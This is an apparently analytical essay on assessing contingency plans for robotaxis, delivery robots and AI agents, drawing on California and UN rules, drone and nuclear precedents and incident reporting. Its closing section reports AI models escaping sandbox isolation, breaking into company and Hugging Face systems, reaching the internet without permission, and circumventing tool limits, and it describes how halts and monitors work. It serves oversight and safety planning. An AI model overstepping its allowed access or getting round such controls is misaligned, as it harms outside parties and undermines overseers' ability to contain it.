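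A fallback that is 99.9% reliable has only about a 74% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, so an applicant who fails the test with a good system will be tempted to repeat it. If an applicant runs ten series of 299 trials and reports only the best, a fallback that is exactly 99% reliable has about a 40% chance of passing, compared with 5% for a single series. The assessor therefore has to see the results of every series.

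The result also applies only to the conditions of the test. Separate figures for dry days, wet days, dry nights and wet nights would take 299 trials each, or 1,196 in total. Repeated simulations are also not necessarily independent. A simulation run 299 times with identical inputs will normally give the same answer each time, so the runs amount to one trial.

At one every two years, 299 exercises with people would take 598 years. Five successes in five exercises show, with 95% confidence, only that the response works at least 55% of the time (0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55). The purpose of exercises is to find faults in the plan, and an exercise that finds none may have been too easy.

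### California's application file

Section 228.08 of the *Order to Adopt*, which California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, lists what a manufacturer must submit before it may deploy autonomous vehicles. The submission combines certifications, descriptions and evidence. The following items are most relevant to contingency planning for a driverless car.

| Subject | What the manufacturer submits | Kind |
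|---|---|---|
| Test driving | At least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads, for most cars | Certified, with mileage data |
| Overall safety | A statement that its own tests satisfy it that the vehicles are safe | Certified |
| Cyber-attack | One sentence on industry standards; part of the safety case | Certified and described |
| Leaving the operational design domain | How the system reacts | Described |
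| Failure of the driving system | How the vehicle comes to a controlled stop, away from traffic where practicable | Described |
| Loss of the communication link | Backups and remaining capabilities | Described |
| Minimal risk condition | How the company deals with the vehicle, including staff roles | Described |
| Safety case | A "comprehensive description", with a description of the evidence | Described |
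| Past performance | Collision reports, braking events and immobilisations from the previous year | Evidence |

The manufacturer must also certify that it meets the new requirements for emergency telephone lines and geofencing. Whoever completes a plan or report signs it under penalty of perjury, and the department can suspend a permit immediately if the manufacturer has misrepresented safety information.

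The description of the minimal risk condition, which includes staff roles, comes closest to a contingency plan. It must cover cars that stop by themselves or are stopped by remote staff, failures of the communication network, and faults in hardware or software. For cyber-attacks, the manufacturer certifies in one sentence that its vehicles follow current industry standards for detecting, resisting and responding to intrusions and false commands.

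The safety case must also cover cybersecurity, which the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* for the 2025 proposal defines broadly to include communications, supporting computer systems and remote assistance. But the rule does not expressly require the manufacturer to assign roles for responding to an intruder. An applicant could therefore name someone to retrieve a car with a broken sensor without naming anyone to shut an attacker out of the fleet.

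The immobilisation records are probably the most useful evidence in the file, because they concern cars that actually got stuck. But they come from test fleets, which may be much smaller than the fleet the company plans to run. The required mileage doesn't supply many cases either. If a test car needed to reach a minimal risk condition once every 10,000 miles (an invented rate), 50,000 miles would produce five cases, the same number as the exercises above. The manufacturer must also supply photographs of the screens, joysticks and other devices its remote staff use. These show that the equipment exists, but not that there are enough staff to use it.

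California's department has more freedom to judge the plan than its counterpart in Texas, which must approve a complete application. In California, the manufacturer must also satisfy the department through testing that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The department can ask for more information and may consult outside experts about the safety case, so it could presumably ask for the results of a load test. The rule requires neither a load test nor an exercise with the city's emergency services.

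A manufacturer can also add cars of an approved model in an approved area without a new assessment. It has to submit an amended application only before it enters a new area, adds a type of road or a vehicle model, changes its operating hours, or raises the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour. For driverless testing permits, the department's 2025 proposal treated adding vehicles as a "basic update", like a change of address. The lack of a new assessment looks like a serious gap, because a plan that works for 100 cars can fail for 1,000, as the queue calculations for the blackout showed. The department can cut the size of a fleet, but only after it finds a reason to intervene.

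### Objections to the safety-case duty

Manufacturers have some reasonable objections to California's safety-case duty. A company can check whether it has met a rule that calls be answered within 30 seconds, but a safety case has no such pass mark, and people can disagree about which "relevant standards and best practices" apply. Officials may lack the expertise to judge a case that a large engineering team took years to write. A company may also fear that competitors will learn too much from the file.

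The adopted text deals with some of these problems. It requires a description of the safety case and its evidence, so the company need not hand over every test record. The company can leave out a required element that does not apply, as long as it explains why. The department can consult outside experts, which helps with the shortage of expertise if it finds experts who do not work for the applicant or its rivals.

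These provisions also weaken the evidence, because a reviewer who reads only a description of it cannot check whether the test results support the claim. A sensible compromise would be for the department to choose a few important claims, such as the time needed to clear a stranded car, and inspect the full records behind them, which would keep most of the company's secrets private. The lack of a pass mark is harder to remedy, since a fixed test that suits a slow shuttle may be useless for a motorway lorry.

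### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's vehicle forum faced the same choice between fixed tests and a safety case, and mostly chose the safety case. On 24 June 2026 it adopted two related texts on automated driving, one for each of the two treaties its members work under. UN Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 Agreement, whose parties recognise one another's approvals. The United States and China are among the parties to the 1998 Agreement, which covers Global Technical Regulation 26. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 Agreement then starts its own process for taking some or all of the text into national law, and gives written notice if it cannot.

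Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it was expected to take effect in about a month, but the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, allows six months for objections. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, the regulation will count as adopted and should enter into force around the end of January 2027.

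Both texts require the manufacturer to run a safety management system throughout the vehicle's life. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft global regulation, explains that this includes periodic independent audits, both internal and external. The manufacturer tests the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and must show that its simulations are credible and identify their limits. It then submits a safety case to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The authority may ask for demonstrations or more tests. Vehicles also need a data recorder, and manufacturers have monitoring duties after deployment.

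The performance requirements contain few numbers. For example, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and if one is unavoidable, the system must aim to reduce its severity. In March, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). The fallback requirements take the same approach and define the "mitigated risk condition" only loosely. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* records changes to these requirements shortly before the vote, between the April 2026 version and the final one.

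There is a good argument for having few fixed tests, because a manufacturer can tune its software to pass a known test, and a successful stop on a straight track is weak evidence of how the vehicle will behave in a tunnel or at a level crossing. An assessor who can question the whole safety case can look for its weakest points. But two assessors may reach different conclusions from the same file, and under the 1958 Agreement other countries normally have to accept the approval of whichever authority the manufacturer approached. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to the countries that receive the vehicles, and the British representative replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. An approval from abroad also cannot show that a tow truck is available in Zurich, so local authorities still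 have to examine that part of the contingency plan.

The value of the safety case also depends on the national approval system. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) describes how European authorities approve a vehicle before sale and must later check, partly by testing samples, that production still matches the approved type. A city could likewise check a sample of each operator's crews and rotas against the plan it approved. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal vehicle standards, which by law must be specific and objective. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not write the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA has instead begun work on voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and emergency crews. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it is accepting comments until 31 July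 2027.

The international motoring federation, FIA, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology". That seems right, because an approval under Regulation 185 will show that a competent authority found the manufacturer's argument convincing, and its value will depend on how rigorously the authority questioned that argument.

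### Grading the plan and the proof separately

SORA, the drone risk assessment method in EASA's guidance, comes from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. Version 2.0, published in 2019, graded an emergency response plan separately for *integrity*, meaning how good the plan is, and *assurance*, meaning how well the operator has proved that it is good.

| Grade | Integrity: what the plan achieves | Assurance: what proves it |
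|---|---|---|
| Low | There is no plan, or it lacks the elements required for medium | The operator declares that it is adequate |
| Medium | It suits the operation, limits escalation, shows how to recognise an emergency, is practical and divides the crew's duties | It follows an accepted standard; the operator has held a representative table-top exercise and keeps training records |
| High | It also significantly reduces the number of people at risk after a loss of control | An independent party has validated the plan, the exercise and the staff's competence; outside organisations named in the plan have agreed to it |

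The plan's overall *robustness* is the lower of the two grades. Even an excellent plan therefore counts as low if the operator has only declared it adequate, as does a weak plan with thorough documentation. In version 2.0, robustness also changed the operation's score for the risk to people on the ground. Low robustness added a point, medium left the score unchanged and high took a point off. A higher score generally meant stricter requirements for the rest of the application.

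Version 2.5, published in 2024, dropped this numerical credit and moved the plan into the requirements for operating procedures. A reasonable argument for the change is that an emergency response plan acts mainly after a crash, when it is too late to reduce the chance of the drone hitting somebody.

The rule that the lower grade counts would be useful well beyond drones. Applied to the California file, it would stop a manufacturer from getting full credit for a fluent description of how it deals with stranded cars until it had shown that it could deal with them. But even the highest grade for the plan in version 2.0 required only a table-top exercise, so an operator could earn it without anyone having timed the response.

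### Exercises before a reactor may run

American nuclear regulation requires more. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made emergency planning a condition of an operating licence. Before licensing a plant, the NRC must find "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. For a conventional large plant, part of the evidence is a full-participation exercise, which the operator holds with the surrounding state and local governments within the two years before the first full-power licence. They repeat the exercise every two years for as long as the plant runs.

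The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assesses the response inside the plant, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) advises it on the response outside. During an exercise, evaluators watch people work in places such as the control room, the county emergency centre and the reception centres for evacuees, and compare what they see with written criteria. A serious failure outside the plant leads to corrective action and another demonstration. Organisers keep the details of the scenario from the participants. They must also vary the scenarios over an eight-year cycle, including an attack on the site and an accident with little or no release of radiation, so that staff do not learn to expect the same sequence.

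The rules require the exercise to test as much of the plans as is reasonably achievable "without mandatory public participation", so nobody has to evacuate. Staff can demonstrate that they would send the buses and sound the sirens, but the time needed to empty the area is still only calculated, and that was the part people doubted most on Long Island.

### How Shoreham was lost

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) built the Shoreham reactor on Long Island's north shore, about 60 miles east of Manhattan. Residents east of the plant would have had to drive towards it to leave the island. During the Three Mile Island accident, the governor of Pennsylvania had advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, a few thousand people in all, but roughly 144,000 people left. If Long Islanders did the same, cars from outside the ten-mile planning zone would block the roads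 for those inside it.

In February 1983 the legislature of Suffolk County, where the plant stood, concluded that no plan would allow a safe evacuation of the area and refused to take part in one. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. LILCO then wrote its own plan, which is the Long Island plan in Clarke's book on fantasy documents. Under this plan, LILCO employees would direct traffic and do other work that normally falls to the police. In 1985 a state court ruled that the company had no legal power to do such work.

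The NRC allowed LILCO to run the reactor at up to 5% of its power that July. In February 1986, FEMA evaluated an exercise in which neither the state nor the county took part. FEMA's regional director, Frank Petrone, resigned two months later after a dispute with headquarters over a statement that the plan gave no reasonable assurance without those governments. In early 1988, an NRC licensing board found that the exercise had revealed fundamental flaws. By then, the commission had changed its rules to let it assume that governments that refused to plan would still do their best in a real emergency. A second exercise in June 1988 went better, and FEMA gave a favourable finding.

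By then the company was negotiating to give up the plant. In February 1989 LILCO agreed to sell it to the state for one dollar, in return for higher electricity rates. The NRC issued a full-power licence that April anyway, but the plant never entered commercial service. It had cost more than five billion dollars, much of which customers paid through their bills.

A plant can get a licence without local support for its plan. Shoreham did, and so did Seabrook in New Hampshire, in March 1990, although Massachusetts had refused to plan for its towns inside the zone. The dispute over evacuation led to Shoreham's closure by delaying the plant for years, which gave its opponents time to negotiate. Whether the evacuation would have worked remained a matter of opinion, since neither exercise could test it with the island's actual traffic.

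### What carries over

The most useful lesson is to find out early whether local agencies will take part. LILCO had spent most of the money before anybody settled whether the surrounding governments would. An authority for driverless vehicles can ask for the views of the police, fire service and traffic centre before a company builds its depots, without giving any of them a veto. The Texas ban on city rules prevents a local refusal from stopping a project, but it doesn't make a fire crew more willing to rehearse. If a plan depends on an agency that has not agreed to help, the assessor should treat that help as missing. The NRC's assumption that officials would do their best may be true, but the commission on the Gulf oil spill found that a lack of practice had serious consequences even when people did their best.

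A robot company could also adopt an equivalent of the NRC's low-power stage by starting with 20 machines while it proves its plan, so that even a complete failure would block only a few streets. Independent evaluators and scenarios that the staff haven't seen would suit robots as well as reactors.

The scale of a nuclear exercise is harder to justify for a stalled delivery robot than for a reactor accident, which could force tens of thousands of people from their homes and so warrants days of work by hundreds of officials. A city with a dozen robot operators could also exhaust its fire service by drilling with each one separately. It could instead hold one joint exercise for all of them, which would also show whether several companies rely on the same towing firm. Single robots break down often enough for the authority to learn from real cases, so the exercise can concentrate on rare events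 such as a blackout or a hijacked fleet.

Two years would also be a long interval for a robotaxi fleet. A reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, while a robotaxi company may change its software every few weeks and multiply its fleet within a year. In addition to tests at fixed intervals, the authority could require a load test each time the fleet doubled. A company that grew from 50 cars to 1,600 would then have to pass five of these tests.

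## Assessing the plan after deployment

A robotaxi company that passed every test in May may have new software, three new cities and twice as many cars by October, and attackers will have had five more months to look for weaknesses. The approval file will still describe the company as it was in May. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) therefore continues the safety work throughout the vehicle's service life, with monitoring, management of changes and updates to the safety case.

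Real emergencies also test things that exercises cannot. Nuclear plants rehearse their emergency plans every two years, but they never evacuate a town to do so. For cars, *Automated vehicles* (2026) points out that the two mandatory safety standards cover driving only until the vehicle stops. It becomes clear mostly in service whether a crew arrives and whether a fire engine can get past the stopped vehicle. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) says monitoring should give an early indication that a system no longer responds as it did when it passed its assessment. Assessors of contingency plans need the same kind of warning about the people and equipment that support the system.

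### Five measures and a short log

An assessor can follow five measures:

- *Time to detect* runs from the start of the trouble until an alarm or a call reaches somebody who can act.
- *Time to contain* runs from the first alarm until somebody takes the action that stops the trouble spreading.
- *Share of fallbacks completed without help* is the proportion in which the unit gets itself out of the way.
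- *Time to clear a stopped unit* runs from standstill until the unit no longer blocks anybody.
- *Time to notify* runs from the first alarm until the police, the permit office or whoever else the plan names has been told.

Suppose the glare of headlamps on a wet Friday stops six of the delivery company's robots on the carriageway.

| Robot | Stopped | Controller knew | Street clear | Minutes to detect | Minutes to clear | Who moved it |
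|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16:10 | 16:10 | 16:12 | 0 | 2 | The robot itself |
| B | 16:45 | 16:46 | 16:48 | 1 | 3 | The robot itself |
| C | 17:20 | 17:21 | 17:29 | 1 | 9 | Field worker |
| D | 17:31 | 17:32 | 17:43 | 1 | 12 | Field worker |
| E | 17:40 | 17:52 | 18:22 | 12 | 42 | Field worker |
| F | 18:05 | 18:06 | 18:08 | 1 | 3 | The robot itself |

The median time to detect a stop is one minute, but robot E's took twelve. Its signal showed it moving, and the controller didn't know it had stopped until a passer-by reported it. If the company took start times from the robots' signals, it would record that stop as beginning at 17:52, and the figures would not show the delay. The median time to clear a stop is six minutes and the mean is almost twelve. Two robots took longer to clear than the ten minutes the company had promised.

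The controller recognised at 18:10 that the stops were related and called every robot off the wet streets, so containment took two hours. A rule ending deliveries in the rain after three stops within an hour would have taken effect at 17:32 and prevented the last two stops, including the worst one. For each robot that needed a field worker, the police were notified within three minutes of the alarm. The permit office was notified at nine on Monday, about 65 hours after the first alarm, although the plan called for notice the next day.

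Three of the six fallbacks needed no help. With so few cases, the true share could lie between about 12% and 88% (a 95% confidence interval), so an assessor needs months of records to see a trend. The company could also improve this figure by waiting twenty minutes before sending anybody, because some robots would free themselves in the meantime. That would make the time to clear worse, so an assessor should look at both figures together.

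### What the UN rules make visible

Under the UN rules of June 2026, manufacturers must continuously monitor and report how their automated vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026). An annex lists the kinds of event they must report to the authority, called "reportable occurrences". One is a failure to achieve a mitigated risk condition when necessary. Regulation 185 is not yet in force, so manufacturers do not yet report under it.

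In April 2026, SAE submitted a paper on this entry. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, SAE noted that the text requires no report when a car reaches the condition but stops in an "unsafe place", which the regulation does not define. The text also requires no report of conflicts with other traffic during the manoeuvre.

Suppose a fleet performs 100 fallbacks in a month. Four cars fail to reach the minimal risk condition, 30 stop in a live lane and 66 reach the shoulder. Under SAE's reading, the authority receives four reports and the fallback looks 96% successful. If stops in a live lane also counted as failures, the authority would receive 34 reports and might ask why a third of the cars could not get off the road.

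The vote in June does not seem to have changed this. GlobalAutoRegs mentions no changes to the reportable occurrences in its summary of the last amendments before the vote. In September the British government still listed reporting after a stop among its open questions, and in October the European Commission proposed candidate amendments on monitoring for the next phase of work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

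SAE has a point, since a manufacturer can hardly report unsafe stops when nobody has defined which stops are unsafe. The rule could instead require manufacturers to report stops that meet a factual criterion, such as every stop in a live lane that lasts longer than two minutes. The authority could then decide which were unsafe.

A second SAE paper proposed still narrower guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a performance issue would count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed it was. This test is sensible for deciding whether to order a recall but poor for deciding what to report, because a new kind of issue has no frequency to analyse when it first occurs.

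### What California collects

California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, whose definitions also apply to commercial service, defines a "vehicle immobilization" as a stop in an active travel lane by a driverless car that cannot continue, so that someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Unlike the UN entry, this definition takes into account where the car stops. It excludes a car that eventually drives on by itself, even after waiting forty minutes for an answer from a remote operator. In the San Francisco blackout, at most 64 of Waymo's 1,593 stops would have qualified.

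For each stop that qualifies, the manufacturer reports the time, the coordinates, how long the car stood there and who moved it. It also reports whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire station, interfered with an emergency scene or stood on rail tracks. Another entry covers whether several of the company's cars were stuck at once within 50 metres of each other. A blackout that strands a car at each of forty junctions could leave that entry blank because the cars may be farther apart, so an assessor should look for clusters in the times and coordinates instead.

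California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies in commercial service to file these reports quarterly, whereas companies testing driverless cars file them monthly. Testing companies must also report hard braking on faster roads, defined as slowing by at least 3 m/s at more than 5 m/s². The deployment rules don't require this. The state therefore receives reports less often and loses one early warning sign just as the fleet starts to grow.

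A separate report covers cars that still need a person ready in the driver's seat. It lists each time that person took over because of a system failure, with a cause such as software, weather or lost communication and an explanation for non-technical readers. The department can calculate the number of takeovers per mile from quarterly mileage figures.

After a collision, the department can ask for sensor data and camera footage, but it can only get what the car has stored. The required recorder must keep at least the 30 seconds before the impact, but the rule sets no minimum for the time afterwards. A recording that ended at the first impact would comply, even though it would leave out any later movement by the car, such as the one Cruise failed to disclose.

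### Crashes and serious incidents

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) summarises its scope as injuries, deaths and significant property damage. The current version, from June 2025, covers crashes in which the automation was active at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies must report the most serious crashes within five days, and lesser ones monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. In March 2026, NHTSA announced that it would seek to extend the collection of these reports "with modifications" (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026). California has written the June 2025 version into its own rules, so companies would still have to report crashes there if NHTSA withdrew the order.

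The order is useful for comparing crash rates but provides little information about contingency plans, because crash data would not include a stationary robotaxi that delays an ambulance for ten minutes.

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, according to a written monitoring plan. Article 73 requires the provider to report any "serious incident" to the national authority. A serious incident is a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider generally has up to 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only 10 for a death and 2 for disrupted infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

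Both articles concern high-risk systems, so they will probably have little practical effect until the postponed requirements for those systems apply, and they will not directly cover cars or civil drones. "Irreversible" is also a high threshold. If software halted a city's trams for an evening, the disruption might not meet it, and the provider could then learn a great deal about its contingency plan without having to report any of it.

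All these duties start from harm or a recognised failure. At a UN meeting in October 2026, the European Commission presented research on earlier warning signs. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the researchers used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American driving dataset. Judged by the distance to the vehicle ahead, a randomly chosen crash looked riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. However, the drivers were human, and following distance does not show whether enough tow trucks are on duty. To spot shortages of that kind, an assessor might track how long remote operators take to answer on ordinary evenings.

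### Changes that reopen the approval

An authority has to decide which changes a company may make without its approval. California requires prior approval for seven. Five were described earlier, such as a new area or a new vehicle model. The other two are a different level of automation and the removal of a restriction, such as a ban on driving in fog.

For any of the seven, the California DMV requires an updated safety case and, for most cars, at least 25,000 miles of testing. The law firm Covington advises manufacturers to allow for the delay. Ten test cars each driving 100 miles a day would need 25 days to cover that distance. The department then has 30 business days to say whether the application is complete, and another 30 to ask for corrections. A company could easily wait four months, and the rule sets no deadline for the final decision.

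The list does not include fleet growth, changes to the driving software or changes to the number of remote operators. A company could therefore replace its driving software entirely without reopening its permit, provided that nothing on the list changes. The safety case may state the expected fleet size, which would give the department a figure to hold the company to.

One benefit of this gap is that manufacturers can release an ordinary security patch at once. California requires them to certify that they will update the software as necessary to improve safety. If every software change required re-approval, vehicles would remain exposed during the review. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each week of exploiting a flaw across a whole fleet. Over sixteen weeks of re-approval, the chance would reach 1 − 0.98^16, or about 28%. Grounding the fleet would remove most of the danger, but a company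 facing four months without income would have a strong reason not to report the flaw.

A rushed patch can introduce the same new fault into every vehicle at once. A pre-agreed procedure for emergency patches should therefore work in stages. The company would notify the authority, install the patch on a few vehicles, and extend it to the rest over several days. The authority would review the patch afterwards and could order it withdrawn. American law already lets medical device makers get approval for specified future changes through a "predetermined change control plan".

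The Netherlands made a broader proposal in October 2026. Authorities would assess how a manufacturer manages its AI, including its data, testing and change control, and would not have to re-approve each updated model, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This would suit software that changes every few weeks. But staff may not follow even a sound procedure, so authorities would also need to inspect some of the updates.

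Repairs can also destroy evidence. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes. An emergency repair procedure should therefore begin by saving a copy of the faulty software and its logs.

### Sanctions and their use in 2026

California DMV describes a range of measures available to the state's department. The mildest is a preliminary information notice, which the department can send after a credible report of an incident. The report may come from another agency, the public or a video online. The department can then send a fuller request for information. It can use these powers for events that fall outside the reporting definitions, such as the forty-minute wait that ended without a tow truck. A company that fails to answer in time risks losing its permit.

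Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic rule. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as a priority because of danger to others. The notice carries no fine. It may be useful to an assessor mainly because someone outside the company wrote it.

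The department's next option is to restrict the service by reducing the number of cars, limiting the area, hours or weather in which they operate, or requiring a person in the vehicle. It can choose the restriction that addresses the specific weakness. If a company can retrieve only ten cars at once, for example, a smaller fleet solves the problem without ending the service.

Suspension and revocation normally require 30 days' written notice. If the department acts immediately, the company can have a hearing within 21 days of requesting one, but the suspension or revocation stays in force in the meantime. To end a suspension, the company must describe how it has dealt with the deficiencies, and the department must be satisfied. A description is weak evidence, for the same reasons as in the original application, so the department should ask for a demonstration before the cars return to the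 road.

A recall is a federal measure for safety defects. For a robotaxi fleet, it often means a software update, plus limits on operation until the update is ready. News Radio 570 WWNC's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026) reports that Waymo voluntarily recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after software problems led some into freeway construction zones. The company restricted its freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. In November, months after the recall and the company's restrictions, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways.

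In early July, NHTSA warned robotaxi companies that they had until the end of the month to stop their vehicles from obstructing first responders, according to News Radio 570 WWNC. San Francisco's supervisors had heard the same complaint at their hearing on the blackout in March. On 31 July, NHTSA opened the comment period on its planned voluntary guidance, which may cover the same problem.

Setting a deadline achieves little unless someone measures what happens afterwards. The federal crash order does not collect reports of obstructions without a crash, so its data cannot show whether the warning worked. California's reports could partly show this, because they record whether each immobilised car blocked an emergency vehicle. The department could compare the quarters after July, allowing for the miles driven. But it might not have these powers for long. Covington notes that the California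 Teamsters, a union, have vowed to take legal action over the rules, and that leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them.

### Whether reporting punishes candour

Companies object that reporting duties penalize those that report honestly. Suppose one company has 100 reportable stops and records 90 of them, while another has 150 and records 60. The more careful company appears to have 50% more stops than the other, and newspapers and city officials will judge it accordingly. Sanctions can add to this disadvantage. California may immediately suspend vehicles that are under an open federal recall of their driving system, so a company that admits a defect early may lose the use of its cars sooner.

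Aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

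NASA removes the details that identify people and publishes the lessons. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents, and the FAA can still act on information from other sources. Under a separate programme, the FAA usually does not fine an airline that promptly discloses its own violation and corrects the cause.

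The aviation model answers part of the objection, because it shows that an authority can learn about near misses without punishing everyone who reports one. It does not support keeping everything confidential, since aviation also has compulsory accident reports. Voluntary reports also cannot give reliable rates, because nobody knows how many people did not report.

The comparison between pilots and companies is also imperfect, because a pilot who reports a near miss has a personal interest in not repeating it, while a company may save money by leaving a weakness unfixed. Protection for those who report might do more good if it covered remote operators and field crews, who often learn of problems first. A confidential channel to an independent body would have let any Cruise employees who knew about the dragging correct the company's incomplete account.

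An authority could keep reports of harmless stops and near misses confidential and publish only the totals. Reports of injuries and blocked emergency vehicles would stay public. The authority would penalise concealment most heavily, so that a company would always do better to report an event than to hide it.

That works only if the authority has a fair chance of noticing unreported stops. It can estimate how many there are by comparing two independent lists. Suppose a company reports 90 stops, the city's dispatchers and police record 40, and 30 appear on both lists. The company reported 30 of the 40 stops the city recorded, or 75%. If it reported the same share of the rest, the total was about 90/0.75 = 120 stops, of which about 20 are on neither list. The true total is probably higher, because a car that blocks a fire engine is likely to appear on both lists, while a car stuck in a quiet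 street at night is likely to appear on neither.

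## AI agents and frontier models

An *AI agent* is a program that uses a language model to browse the web, write code and act through accounts such as e-mail. Its contingency plan needs the same parts as a delivery robot's, but several of them are harder to define. A passer-by can see a stranded robot and report it, but an agent that fails leaves no physical sign. It may be working on a thousand websites at once, and the people it harms may not know that an agent was involved. These difficulties matter most for *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models, because a few companies train them and many others build agents on them.

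### Whether a halted agent is in a safe state

Suppose the delivery company asks an agent to move 200 prescriptions from its robots to bicycle couriers. For each patient, the agent has to cancel one delivery and book another. If it cancels all 200 first and someone halts it after 90 bookings, 110 patients have no delivery booked. If it instead handles one patient at a time, booking the new delivery before cancelling the old one, a halt leaves at most one patient with two deliveries.

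Halting an AI agent leaves it in a safe state only if the agent works in an order that tolerates interruption. Database programmers use *transactions*, groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail, but an agent working across several companies' websites usually has no such protection. It can cancel a booking or compensate for a wrong payment with a refund, but it cannot recall an e-mail that somebody has read. A contingency plan could require a person's approval for actions that nobody can reverse or compensate for. To test the plan, an assessor can halt the agent at random moments and examine what it left behind.

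A halt may also fail to stop some of an agent's work. A program the agent started, a payment it scheduled or a task it passed to another agent can continue after the model has stopped.

### OpenAI's halt and the pause of September 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company controls its models from training to public release. The most detailed account of it is in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A central system called Control Room can stop the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function. If Control Room fails, frontier research jobs stop producing output. This fail-safe design suits research because research can be delayed.

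Halting a system quickly is only part of responding to an incident. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

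A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set a 30-minute limit for the company's most serious alerts. If staff cannot show within that time that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. If the September alert was of that kind, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours.

When many agents work together, a delay in stopping them can allow far more actions. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. If each took one action every five seconds (an invented rate), they would take 70,000 actions during a 35-second halt and 18 million in two and a half hours. An assessor should therefore time the whole response, including the decision to stop.

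Control Room covers research jobs. For a released model, the developer can refuse requests on its own computers and ask cloud companies that host the model to do the same. It cannot halt a stolen copy. Nor can it halt an *open-weight* model, whose files anybody may download, because the copies run on other people's machines. A plan for stopping "the model" should list where copies run, who can stop each group, and which ones nobody can stop.

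### Conditions for restarting

OpenAI's August account also covers the restart after a more serious event in July. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, an internal service that the models were misusing became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and the security response began the next day. The outage was therefore one sign of the problem, and a contingency plan can use this kind of effect as a trigger before anyone has diagnosed the cause.

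OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs one by one. It prioritized moving work on safety and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) to better-protected systems. It also paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

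Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also paused some training after its models took unauthorised actions during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the teams Anthropic reassigned had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous roles. Both companies had conditions for restarting, but each judged for itself whether it had met them.

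OpenAI and Anthropic also reduced what robot operators would call the operational design domain. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection, and Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations. The drawback is that tests of web research are less realistic on a disconnected computer.

### Actions on other people's systems

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of model behaviour that affected outsiders. Models exploited software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a token or payment, and used link-shortening services to get around a limit on one of their tools. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases found so far to be minimal.

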